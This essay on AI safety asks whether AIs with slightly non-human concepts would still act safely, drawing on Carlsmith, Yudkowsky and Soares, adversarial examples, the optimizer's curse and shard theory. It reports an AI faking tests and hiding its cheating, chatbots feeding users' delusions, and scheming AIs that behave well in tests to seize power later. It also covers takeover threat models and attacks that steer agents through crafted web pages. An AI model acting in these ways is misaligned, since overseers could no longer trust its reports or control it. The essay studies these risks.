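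Caring about another person is easier to check than values in general, because it aims at that person's good. If an argument persuades a nurse that a patient's suffering doesn't matter, the nurse can still see that the patient is worse off but no longer minds. We can recognize this as a loss of care even though philosophers can disagree about whether the nurse's new values are mistaken.

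## Can an AI with imperfect concepts still act well enough?

A devoted nurse who misreads drug labels may do more harm than an indifferent nurse who reads them correctly, so knowing whether someone cares doesn't settle whether to rely on them. Similarly, an AI might do a job well enough without caring about anyone and without having quite the same concepts as people. Whether it does depends on the situations that come up in the job, how often the AI gets them wrong, and how much harm its mistakes do.

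### Picking cats and picking actions

Carlsmith wrote his November 2025 essay partly in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As he reconstructs their argument, current training methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training. Such an AI would most want a world that people would find worthless, and if it were far more capable than people, it could take over and create that world. Carlsmith thinks the strange drives are plausible, but he doesn't think they guarantee disaster.

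1. People don't need an AI whose long-term goals they would be happy to see it pursue without limit. They need one that follows instructions and turns down options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.
2. Following instructions resembles classification. The AI has to identify which of its options fit a common-sense reading of the instructions, then choose one. An image model can likewise identify which of a set of pictures contain cats, then choose one.
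3. Image models that learn from accurately labelled pictures also do well on new kinds of pictures, even though adversarial examples show that they don't classify as people do.
4. So an AI that learns from accurately labelled choices may also do well on new kinds of choices, even if its concepts aren't quite human.

Joe Carlsmith assumes that a capable AI can tell which options fit its instructions, and asks whether it would keep choosing them in situations that training didn't cover. He also points out that a wrong choice needn't be a disaster, since an AI could depart from its instructions by behaving oddly without trying to gain power. He made the same point in a December 2025 talk, after joining the AI company Anthropic, using the example of a classifier that labels a gorilla a school bus because of some added static. He said that "imperfect generalization doesn't mean catastrophically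 bad generalization".

Carlsmith says he is no expert on the evidence for step 3. On the RobustBench leaderboard, even the best model misclassifies about 7% of CIFAR-10 pictures corrupted by effects such as fog, blur and noise. That error rate is good enough for sorting holiday photographs, but an AI that misjudged instructions as often would be dangerous with access to a bank account. So the comparison supports the claim that good behaviour in new situations isn't hopeless for an AI with strange concepts, but it doesn't show that the behaviour will be good enough.

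Step 2 also leaves out that an AI carrying out long tasks has to come up with many of its own options, whereas someone gives the image model its pictures. The more inventive the AI is, the less its options will resemble those that people labelled in training.

### Honesty and "schmonesty"

To show how a slightly wrong concept might still be safe, Carlsmith imagines two AIs. One has the ordinary human concept of honesty and won't lie even when a lie would increase its power. The other has a different concept, "schmonesty", which leads to the same behaviour throughout training and testing but differs from honesty in some other cases. Carlsmith thinks that if honesty keeps the first AI safe, schmonesty may keep the second safe too, because the two concepts may also agree in the new cases that matter.

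He doesn't say how the two concepts differ, but suppose an AI learns from written conversations never to write a false sentence, and learns nothing about misleading charts. When a company asks it for a sales chart, it might choose a scale that hides a bad year, which would be dishonest. But if its operators mainly need a truthful answer when they ask whether it has copied itself to another computer, schmonesty would serve them as well as honesty.

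People's concepts differ in this way too. In Carlsmith's example, Bob and Sally both value honesty and agree about nearly all everyday cases, but they would disagree about some bizarre ones. If we trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, this difference gives us some reason to doubt Bob, but not to expect him to lie. The comparison is partly fair, but Bob and Sally have similar brains and learned the word "honesty" from people who used it in similar ways, so an AI's concept might differ from Sally's far more than Bob's does. Carlsmith accepts that whether a difference is tolerable is a matter of degree.

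In the example, Carlsmith also generously assumes that the honest AI doesn't look for ways to seize power while remaining technically honest, doesn't become obsessed with avoiding any risk of a falsehood, and doesn't build another AI to lie on its behalf. Preventing these behaviors is hard even for a system with a perfectly human concept of honesty. The example shows only that a solution can still work when honesty is replaced with something close to it.

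Much of Carlsmith's optimism rests on the difference between a rule about actions and a goal for the future. An honest person refuses to tell a lie now, even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later, because they are testing each action rather than trying to minimise the total number of lies. If the test is slightly wrong, they misjudge some actions, but an extremely powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal for the whole future directs everything it does towards that goal. Carlsmith knows of arguments, which he considers underdeveloped, that a small error in such a goal would ruin the outcome. He has seen no comparable argument that a small error in a rule against seizing power would lead an AI to seize it. He suspects that following such a rule is more like recognising unfamiliar cats than like producing the most cat-like image possible, which would require a much more accurate concept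 of a cat.

But the lack of an argument that such rules are fragile mostly shows that few people have studied the question, so it isn't evidence that the rules are sturdy.

### A world of unfamiliar situations

Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison with today's systems fails as AI becomes more capable. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on their book's website, they argue that for a superintelligence "practically every choice becomes extreme", because it has options that no person or AI has had before. It would constantly meet situations radically unlike its training, which today's AIs may meet only occasionally. They compare this to the food in a modern shop, almost all of which is extreme by the standards of what our ancestors could eat.

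*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* argues that good behaviour in ordinary situations can't tell us much about an AI's drives. An AI might deeply want to help, or it might have stranger drives that merely happen to line up with helpfulness under typical conditions. Either would be helpful most of the time, so one has to look at unusual cases to tell them apart. The analogy is with evolution, which "trained" people to pass on their genes. People's drives did this well enough in prehistoric conditions, but once people had the technology, they invented birth control and birth rates collapsed.

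Yudkowsky and Soares cite several cases from 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking the tests. According to one user, it apologised when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. Chatbots also fed some users' delusions, although the same models would readily say this was harmful when asked in general terms. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a model might have trouble using that knowledge six hours into a conversation, or might have goals other than being friendly. Either way, being able to describe good behaviour didn't ensure that the models behaved well.

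Carlsmith objects that pessimists often count strange behaviour in new situations as evidence for their view without counting good behaviour in new situations against it. A reader replied in the comments that Yudkowsky and Soares would expect today's AIs to behave well in many new situations, so this behaviour shouldn't reassure them much. That reply is reasonable if the situations are only slightly new, but it becomes weaker as the range of situations grows. A theory that predicted good behaviour right up to the moment of disaster would also be very hard to test.

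Carlsmith's main answer is that dangerous situations needn't be very different from the safe ones in which an AI was trained and tested. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, test it thoroughly at that level, and then give it more freedom without changing its abilities. In the talk, he compared this to deploying a computer copy of a person's brain. It would be sensible to get to know the person first, and to avoid giving them an intelligence-enhancing drug just as they started a dangerous job. Developers could also keep training the AI on a random sample of its real work. If the AI couldn't tell which cases were in the sample, the dangerous ones wouldn't look any different to it from those it had trained on.

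This plan's success would depend on developers having the patience to follow it and the ability to judge the AI's work. It is also less useful against an AI that invents something new, because nobody can test how an AI will use an option that doesn't yet exist. The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly describing a superintelligence, while Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could then help people work out how to make their successors safe.

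### Where the comparison with cat pictures fails

Carlsmith says that the comparison leaves out scheming, in which an AI behaves well during tests so that it can gain power later. A classifier that does well on cat pictures isn't trying to mislead anyone about how it will do on the next batch. If an AI is scheming, its good test results are almost no evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to gain power. Carlsmith is very worried about scheming and thinks strange drives could lead to it. His argument applies only after someone has ruled out scheming by other means. As of late 2025, he hadn't seen an AI reason that its ideal world was worthless to people and that it should therefore deceive them, but he added that this could change fast.

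He also grants that an AI that might destroy the world must be far more reliable than an image model. Strange concepts make any level of reliability harder to check. If we knew that a classifier sorted cats exactly as people do, we could predict its answer to a new picture by looking at the picture ourselves. Without that knowledge, we have to rely on testing and on what we can learn about how such systems generalize to new cases.

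Some of the difficulties would remain even if the AI's concepts were perfectly human. An AI that wants to make money for its owner and also to avoid lying has to give honesty the right weight. It will lie when enough money is at stake if the weight is too low, and it may be too cautious about saying anything false to be useful if the weight is too high. Carlsmith doubts that absolute prohibitions would solve this, and expects that developers will have to strike a balance.

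He is therefore much less optimistic overall than the comparison with cat pictures might suggest. He thinks it is possible that powerful AIs with strange motives would follow instructions safely, but he calls the prospect "extremely scary" and says people should be "trying extremely hard not to bet on it".

### Faces with noses

A more optimistic argument draws on how well machines have learned human faces, which are also complicated. It responds to Yudkowsky's worry that human values are "fragile", meaning that leaving out a single component could ruin the result. For example, an AI that valued everything people value except variety might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet image generators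 trained on photographs don't leave out noses. Almost none of the portraits on a website of computer-generated faces looked anatomically odd to Grace, though one was made of neon green goo.

On this account, a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, and an adult listing human values might forget boredom. A system that learns from vast numbers of examples makes different and usually smaller mistakes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives a similar example from language. English speakers say "a big old red car" and not "a red old big car", and language models follow this order although nobody programmed it into them.

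Grace adds that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different values depending on how their thinking happened to go. An AI whose values fell within that range might be no worse than another person. So a proof that training is imperfect wouldn't show that disaster follows. Showing that would require knowing how close an AI's values must be to human values to avoid disaster, and Grace says that nobody knows this.

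The argument is strong against the fear that a machine will leave out something obvious, but Yudkowsky seems to have moved away from that fear. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says the book doesn't rely much on the old argument, because current methods are too crude to produce an AI whose values are only slightly wrong. He now expects an AI to get some of its values roughly right on its training examples and then, in other situations, to pursue them towards something very different from what anyone hoped.

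A model can also predict well without sharing people's concepts. A generator that draws convincing portraits has learned what typical faces look like, but it may still differ from people in which odd images it counts as faces and which images it treats as similar. Salvatore and colleagues found that networks that label photographs of cats very accurately can also classify a vast range of static as cats. An AI that acts on its own will have to judge untypical examples, while a portrait generator only has to produce typical ones.

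Faces are also unusually easy to check. Anyone can spot a missing nose, so errors in the training pictures are rare and errors in the results are obvious. People are much worse at recognising a good economic policy or fifty-year plan. If the people labelling the examples approve of a harmful plan, a machine that learns perfectly from their labels will also rate it as good.

A system can model something without becoming like it. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that "a predictor of birds does not become a bird". Grace's argument gives some reason to expect that an AI will have a good picture of human values, but to act well, the AI also has to use that picture when it chooses.

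### What the failures say about our understanding

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a classifier's failures matter even if they occur only on images built mathematically to fool it and no attacker ever appears, because they show how little anyone understands about what the classifier has learned. A test score measures how often the classifier was right, but without knowing what rule it was following, it is hard to say where the good performance will stop.

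The essay describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million test points. But the boundary it had learned was slightly squashed, cutting into the inner sphere in some directions and bulging beyond the outer one in others, so the network misclassified some points on each sphere. A person who noticed that every point was either 1 or 1.3 from the centre could have classified them all correctly.

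The perfect test score still means something. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for small $p$,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ten million tests without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3 in 10 million. That is excellent for random points, but it doesn't show that the network had learned what a sphere is, and it gives no protection against someone who searches for points the network gets wrong.

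Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano were already disagreeing, in a 2018 exchange that the essay reprints, about whether better training could remove such flaws. Yudkowsky predicted that systems trained by the usual methods would keep "weird squiggles", and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that a large enough network with enough data would probably become robust through adversarial training. In 2024 the essay leaned tentatively towards Christiano's view, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues had found that perturbations from robust models also change what people see. That view is harder to defend given the enormous amount of computing power that Bartoldson and colleagues forecast would be needed, and the disagreements that Reznik and colleagues found between robust models and people.

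Even complete success with images might not carry over to actions. A commenter on the essay points out that adversarial training needs a description of what the attacker may do and correct labels for the altered examples, both of which are available for images. Nobody has a comparable limit on how much an attacker may change the situations in which an AI might act. A small change can also reverse which action is right, as when someone adds the word "not" to an instruction, so trainers can't just copy the label from a similar case.

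They could ask people to judge each new case instead. The comment objects that this would be slow and expensive, given how many examples current methods need, and that people's judgements may fail on cases a machine has selected. The second problem also affects Carlsmith's argument, which assumes accurate labels from the start. He hopes AI assistants can help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone, so it would be important that the assistants don't share the same blind spots.

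### A hundred errors in ten million decisions

Suppose an AI makes the wrong choice only once in 100,000 decisions, which is far better than any image classifier on RobustBench. If people use it for ten million decisions, they should expect

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 100 \text{ errors.}$$

Whether the AI is safe to use depends not only on that number but also on how much harm each error does. Misfiling a hundred out of ten million holiday photographs would be trivial, but giving fatal doses to a hundred out of ten million patients would be a catastrophe, even if all the others got the right medicine.

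Errors usually vary in how much harm they do. Suppose 99 errors cost £10 each and one costs £10 million. The 99 small errors add up to £990, less than 0.01% of the total cost. A developer who eliminated all of them would cut the error rate by 99% and leave the harm almost unchanged. For the same reason, an AI that stops unnecessarily to ask for help can be safer than one that makes fewer errors but deletes records when it fails.

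The worst errors are also the hardest to measure. If one error in a thousand is disastrous, disasters occur at a rate of one in 100 million decisions. Over ten million decisions, that gives about a 10% chance of at least one disaster. By the formula above, testers would need about 300 million trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that. The trials would also have to resemble the situations that the AI will face.

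It also matters whether errors occur separately or together. Companies can run thousands of identical copies of one AI, and copies given the same input will tend to make the same mistake. Suppose the ten million decisions come from 1,000 different inputs, each sent to 10,000 copies that always agree.

| | Errors occur independently | All 10,000 copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 100 | 100 |
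| Chance of no errors at all | Practically zero | About 99% |
| What a bad outcome looks like | Perhaps 120 scattered errors | 10,000 errors at once |

The average is the same in both columns, but the risks are very different. If errors are scattered, people find out early that the AI makes mistakes and can plan for them, whereas an AI with shared errors will most likely have a perfect record until thousands of copies fail at once. Carlsmith hopes that if a few copies of an AI go wrong on strange inputs, the great majority can help deal with those few. That is realistic if the failures are scattered, but not if the same input affects every copy.

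Shared errors also defeat the safeguard of having a second AI approve each decision. If each AI is wrong once in 100,000 decisions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same decision once in 10 billion. Over ten million decisions, the expected number of errors that get through falls from 100 to 0.001. But if the second AI has exactly the same weaknesses as the first, it approves every mistake, and the number stays at 100.

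Separately trained image classifiers often seem to share weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues, for instance, found that a committee of twelve networks was about as easy to fool as a single network. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks that had learned in different ways, so a checker trained differently may be more useful than several copies of the same one. Even then, a figure such as one in 100,000 applies only to inputs that arrive by chance. Someone who finds one of the rare inputs that fool both AIs can send it as often as they like.

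## Does the answer change when something is searching for the failures?

Images that fool a classifier are very rare among the pictures people take, but a computer can find them very easily. How often a classifier fails therefore depends on whether something is choosing its inputs based on how the classifier responds.

Often nothing is searching for the failures. When a classifier labels photographs from people's phones, a picture that fools it turns up only by chance. In other cases an outside attacker is searching, like the program that researchers trained to beat KataGo at Go. An AI's own planning can also be a search. Suppose an AI thinks up many plans, scores each by how good it looks, and carries out the one with the highest score. If it badly overrates a few plans, it is more likely to choose one of them, even though nobody is trying to fool it.

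### One plan in a million

Suppose an AI judges plans well, except that it badly overrates one plan in a million and scores that plan above every sound one. If it considers $n$ plans, drawn independently, and takes the one with the highest score, the chance that it picks an overrated plan is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n$$

| Plans considered | Average number of overrated plans among them | Chance of choosing one |
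|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically certain |

The AI's judgement is equally good in every row. If it picked one of the billion plans at random, it would still have only a one-in-a-million chance of choosing an overrated one. The danger comes from ranking all the plans and choosing the one it rates highest.

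The example's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that overrated plans score higher than every sound plan, which is the worst kind of error. The second is that plans are drawn at random, although a real planner thinks mostly of plans that resemble ones it already knows.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate. This happens even when errors are small and unbiased, because an option is more likely to come top if its estimate happens to be too high.

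*Optimizer's curse* reproduces one of their illustrations, in which three options are each worth zero. Each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

More options increase the disappointment, but they may also increase the benefit of choosing. If the true values also vary, following a normal distribution with the same spread as the errors, the winner's true value is on average half its score.

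| Options compared | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 billion | 8.6 | 4.3 |

Someone who compares a billion options is more disappointed than someone who compares three, but also gets a much better option, so the optimizer's curse is not always a reason to search less. Searching more does harm when the largest errors are much larger than any real difference between the options, as in the one-in-a-million example.

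Adversarial images suggest that classifiers make errors of this dangerous kind. The network assigned far higher confidence to "gibbon" for the altered panda picture than to "panda" for the original. Carlsmith describes the corresponding worry about values, which researchers call extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong measure of what is good may agree with the right one on familiar options, but a powerful search also covers a vast number of unfamiliar options, where the two measures may be barely related. He adds that he hasn't seen anyone work out this argument rigorously.

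Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates using Bayesian statistics, a remedy they call "disciplined skepticism". In the second example, this means halving every estimate. The adjusted estimates are right on average, so the disappointment disappears. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the same option stays on top. The remedy also depends on knowing what the errors are like. If an analyst assumed normally distributed errors but one plan in a million had a wildly inflated score, halving that score would still leave it far above the rest.

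### Values that guide the search

Supporters of shard theory, an account of how motives work in people and might work in AIs, argue that an agent's own planning needn't be this dangerous. They describe a value as a large collection of learned influences on decisions, or "shards", each active in certain circumstances. A person who values sweets takes one when it is in view, plans to get some when hungry, and salivates on hearing the word. The person would still value sweets if they didn't salivate.

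People's values can also differ without anything going wrong. One pupil cares slightly more about grades and practises exam technique, while another cares slightly more about learning and forgets a quiz because of an interesting physics book. Both care about school, and both will probably do well.

The central claim is that a person's values direct their search for plans and are not the target of that search. Suppose a scientist scanned the brain of someone who loves sweets and worked out what would make the relevant circuits respond most strongly. It would probably be something bizarre with no sweets in it. This adversarial example wouldn't show that the person's love of sweets was fake, and the person would have no reason to look for it.

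A story illustrates the difference. A mother wants her son to work hard at school, and she can somehow choose what he cares about. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first, he would behave much the same either way.

If a son cares about his mother's judgement, he will learn how she forms it as he gets cleverer. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that keep her son near the gym. He starts spending more time there and less on his work. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that writing certain strange symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, would raise her rating from the usual 8 or 9 to 10 million.

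If he cares about working hard, the symbols are useless to him, because writing them isn't work. When his friends talk about a video game before school, he predicts that he will daydream about it in maths class, so he finds an excuse to leave. He may still misjudge which plans involve hard work, but he isn't searching for plans that he would misjudge.

Supporters add that an agent able to predict the effects of its own thinking can steer away from inputs that would fool it. For example, if an AI that wants to make diamonds imagined a brilliant manipulator in enough detail, the manipulator would persuade it to rate some useless plan extremely highly. But the AI can recognize beforehand that imagining manipulators is a bad way to get diamonds, and work on its manufacturing methods instead. It then never considers the useless plan, even though that plan would have won any comparison.

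People can protect themselves in the same way. In another of the supporters' examples, a man is kind to his wife everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes angry and abusive. If he knows this and isn't already there, his kindness will lead him to stay away and to try to overcome the tendency. Frankfurt could count those efforts as evidence that the man cares about her. Pettit would be harder to satisfy, because he thinks even cruelty in a scenario that never happens can count against love.

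If this is right, the existence of adversarial inputs doesn't imply that a capable agent will find and act on them. This point helps the optimist, but it assumes the agent has good values to begin with.

### Can an agent choose plans without grading them?

Any agent that chooses between plans has to evaluate them somehow, and critics doubt that it matters much whether the evaluation counts as a value or a grade. Supporters have sketched an example planner that starts with a plan to do nothing, comes up with five possible changes, predicts their results, and adopts the first change that would lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. To critics, this looks like an ordinary program for maximizing a score.

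Supporters reply that they object only to agents whose main or only aim is a high grade. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother, then picks the one that sounds most fun, isn't trying to find the plan that would get the highest possible rating for fun. They also think it matters how an agent comes up with its plans. An agent that learned by making diamonds will mostly think of ways to make diamonds, while one that learned by impressing a judge will think of ways to impress the judge, including tricks. But they admit they haven't managed to define the difference precisely.

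Considering only a few plans isn't enough to make an agent safe. A planner that considered five changes in each of a thousand rounds would consider 5,000 plans. If the changes were random, it would have only a 0.5% chance of finding an overrated plan in the earlier example. But attacks on images also work by making one small improvement after another, and they succeed quickly because they follow the gradient of the score. A planner that learned which changes raised its own ratings might reach overrated plans in the same way. This would be less likely if it mostly considered sensible changes, as supporters expect of a well-trained agent.

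### When the value itself is slightly wrong

Critics also argue that an imperfect value can do as much damage as an imperfect judge. The mother might accidentally raise a son who values difficult tasks and signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades collapse. If trainers mistakenly reward an AI for holding a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, it may come to value pictures of diamonds. The AI wouldn't be exploiting any error by its own standards, but the result would be as useless to its designers as if it had fooled a judge.

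Supporters answer that having different values isn't the same as searching for errors. A child who prefers mochas to a parent's lattes isn't looking for ways to disagree. Someone obsessed with pink diamonds and someone obsessed with white ones would both make diamonds, but an agent trying to maximize a judge's estimate of how many diamonds it had made might make none.

The coffee example shows that some differences are harmless, but it doesn't show which ones. Supporters accept that a powerful AI with the wrong values would be disastrous. They also accept that a small change in the relative strength of an AI's values might sometimes change its behaviour drastically, and they consider this an important source of danger.

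Critics also argue that a good judge would see all the reasoning behind a plan as well as the finished plan, and would reject any proposal to look for weaknesses in the judge. Supporters doubt that anyone could build a judge secure against an agent of similar ability that was trying to deceive it. That doubt is reasonable given how often new attacks have defeated defended image classifiers, but it doesn't show that instilling the right value would be easier. Trainers also need to recognise good behaviour to teach a value, although they would need to be right about the behaviour they rewarded rather than about every plan an agent might come up with to impress a judge.

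### What the agent can't foresee

The man with the holiday home can avoid it because he knows about it. But an agent can't avoid an input that would fool it if nothing about the input seems suspicious beforehand. Supporters concede that their diamond-making AI would sometimes make such mistakes. They expect the mistakes to be modest, because a planner that finds an error by accident isn't searching for the largest one. For example, someone who is in a bad mood while considering one of three research projects may wrongly reject it, but probably won't die as a result.

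This reply is less reassuring if the agent becomes more intelligent, because it may then consider far more options. Supporters think an agent that cares about diamonds would refuse to become "smarter" in a way that made it delude itself, since that would lead to fewer diamonds. But the agent would then have to work out which changes to its own mind were safe. Critics suspect that many people with decent values would still harm themselves if they could edit their own brains.

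Another difficulty is that intelligent agents sometimes unify values that began as separate habits. Suppose the hard-working boy has to study alone on a tropical island, where his grandmother bakes cakes all day and he can put off recorded lectures forever. His old habits, such as walking away from distracting friends, don't help there. He has to recognise "working hard" as his goal and look for new ways to achieve it. A kind adult might likewise notice what various kind impulses have in common, turn it into a single principle, and follow that principle to an extreme that goes against the original impulses.

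This seems a serious problem for the claim that values are never the target of a search. Making a goal explicit helps an agent cope in unfamiliar places, which people would want from a capable AI. But it also lets the agent search much harder for whatever scores highest under its stated goal. The boy can keep some protection by stopping when he has a good enough plan and by continuing to take his other values into account.

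### Recognising a cat and producing the most cat-like image

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without relying on shard theory. He contrasts recognising an unfamiliar cat with producing the most cat-like image possible, where the search can exploit errors in the concept. A concept that is right about nearly all real photographs may be good enough for recognition, but the image that best fits it may still be strange.

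Carlsmith thinks honesty usually works more like recognition. An honest person rules out actions that aren't honest enough, then chooses among the rest on other grounds, such as which would get the job done. Carlsmith calls this using honesty as a filter. The person doesn't look for the most honest action, which might involve spending the day telling strangers true facts. He hopes an AI could similarly reject options for seizing power without trying to find the action least like seizing power.

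Whatever an AI is maximizing can still select for its filter's mistakes. Suppose an AI considers a billion ways to make money, and 10 million of them are dishonest. Its filter lets every honest plan through and catches all but one in a thousand of the dishonest ones, which leaves 10,000. If the AI picked at random from the plans that passed, it would have about a 0.001% chance of picking a dishonest one. If it picks the most profitable plan that passed, and one of those 10,000 is more profitable than every honest plan, it is certain to pick a dishonest one.

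Carlsmith recognises this problem, which he calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor". When a rule blocks one harmful route to an AI's goal, the AI may find a similar route that the rule doesn't cover. He accepts that a slight error in honesty could be dangerous if honesty is all that restrains an AI with an ambitious goal. The problem is worst when an AI has many ways to seize power, so he also wants people to restrict its options from outside.

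He is more hopeful about an AI whose basic motive is to follow instructions and which pursues profit only because it was told to. If its idea of following instructions breaks down in a strange situation, its pursuit of profit may break down too. That would make it less useful, but a less useful AI is easier to deal with than one that keeps pursuing profit after its restraint has failed.

He also considers an AI that did try to be as honest as possible. The most honest action might be quite different from the one that best fits "schmonesty", his slightly different concept, but neither would necessarily involve taking over the world. Long-term goals are more dangerous in this respect, because power helps with almost any of them, whether slightly wrong or exactly right.

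### What the highest-scoring images look like

To test whether a learned concept survives maximization, some people have suggested finding the image that a classifier scores highest for "cat". If that image looked like a cat, one might hope that the world a machine rates as best would also look good to people.

One way to look for such an image is to ask an image generator for the most cat-like picture possible. Carlsmith finds that this gives quite reasonable results. But he leans towards searching for the input that gets the highest score, because a model's answer to a request may differ from what its internal concept responds to most strongly, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them.

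For ordinary networks, such searches generally produce images that don't look like cats. The images Salvatore and colleagues produced for "cat", for example, looked like static. Researchers who try to picture what a part of a network responds to also tend to get noise and fine, meaningless patterns unless they restrict the search, for instance by penalising noise or requiring the image to keep its score when shifted slightly.

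Images from robust networks are much easier to recognise. People could identify animals in some of those from the same study, and in pictures that Gaziv and colleagues made from pure noise. So searching for a high score doesn't inevitably produce the strange results seen with ordinary networks.

Neither result quite shows what a true maximum looks like. Salvatore and colleagues stopped searching as soon as the probability passed 90%, so they found images near the static they had started from. A real photograph of a cat might score just as high. Gaziv and colleagues limited how far the search could move from its starting image. An image can be recognisable as a dog and still be badly distorted, and a longer search might distort it further.

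Even if static scored only as high as real cats, it would be a problem for a system that aimed only at the score. A machine that fills a food bowl whenever its classifier reports a cat works fine as long as nobody holds a picture of static up to the camera. But if the machine could act freely and its only goal was a high "cat" score, it could put a screen of static in front of its own camera and ignore real cats, so the same classifier would be useless as a goal.

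The images therefore support the claim that recognition is less demanding than maximization, but they don't show which of the two a future AI would do. They also provide little evidence about what would happen if an AI maximized a concept such as welfare, where a bad result would be much harder to spot than a picture of static.

### Attackers from outside

Supporters of shard theory may be right about how an AI plans, but that would protect the AI only from failures that its own search might lead it to. An outside attacker chooses inputs that the AI would never have looked for. The man who avoids his holiday home is safe as long as he decides where to go, but an enemy could take him there blindfolded, or redecorate the house so that he didn't recognise it until too late. Supporters accept this limit, and agree that even the boy who cares about working hard could be fooled by a hostile person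 who controlled what he saw and heard.

Attackers also weaken the argument that an AI needs to behave well only on the inputs it will actually meet, because those inputs then depend partly on the AI's weaknesses. A flaw that affects one input in a million may never appear in testing, but a program that tried 10 million random inputs would almost certainly find it. Attackers who learn from each failed attempt can find it much faster.

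An AI's own planning can also lead it to an attacker. Suppose it is comparing suppliers for a company and reads their websites. One supplier has tested many versions of its page on similar AIs and published the one that makes its offer look best. The AI may compare only five offers, but that doesn't protect it, because the supplier has already searched for a page that would mislead it.

An AI that cared about people would have reasons to guard against such attacks. It could ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, check surprising claims against a separate source, and tell its operators about its known weaknesses. The man could likewise warn his wife about the holiday home. These precautions work best when an attack looks unusual or the stakes are obvious, and are less useful against an input that looks ordinary, like the altered panda photograph.

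The AI's operators can also limit how many attempts each person gets. If one random input in a million works, an attacker limited to 1,000 random attempts has about a 0.1% chance of success. But adversarial examples often transfer between models, so an attacker may be able to search for one on a similar model that has no limit. An input found that way may work on the first attempt against the operators' model.
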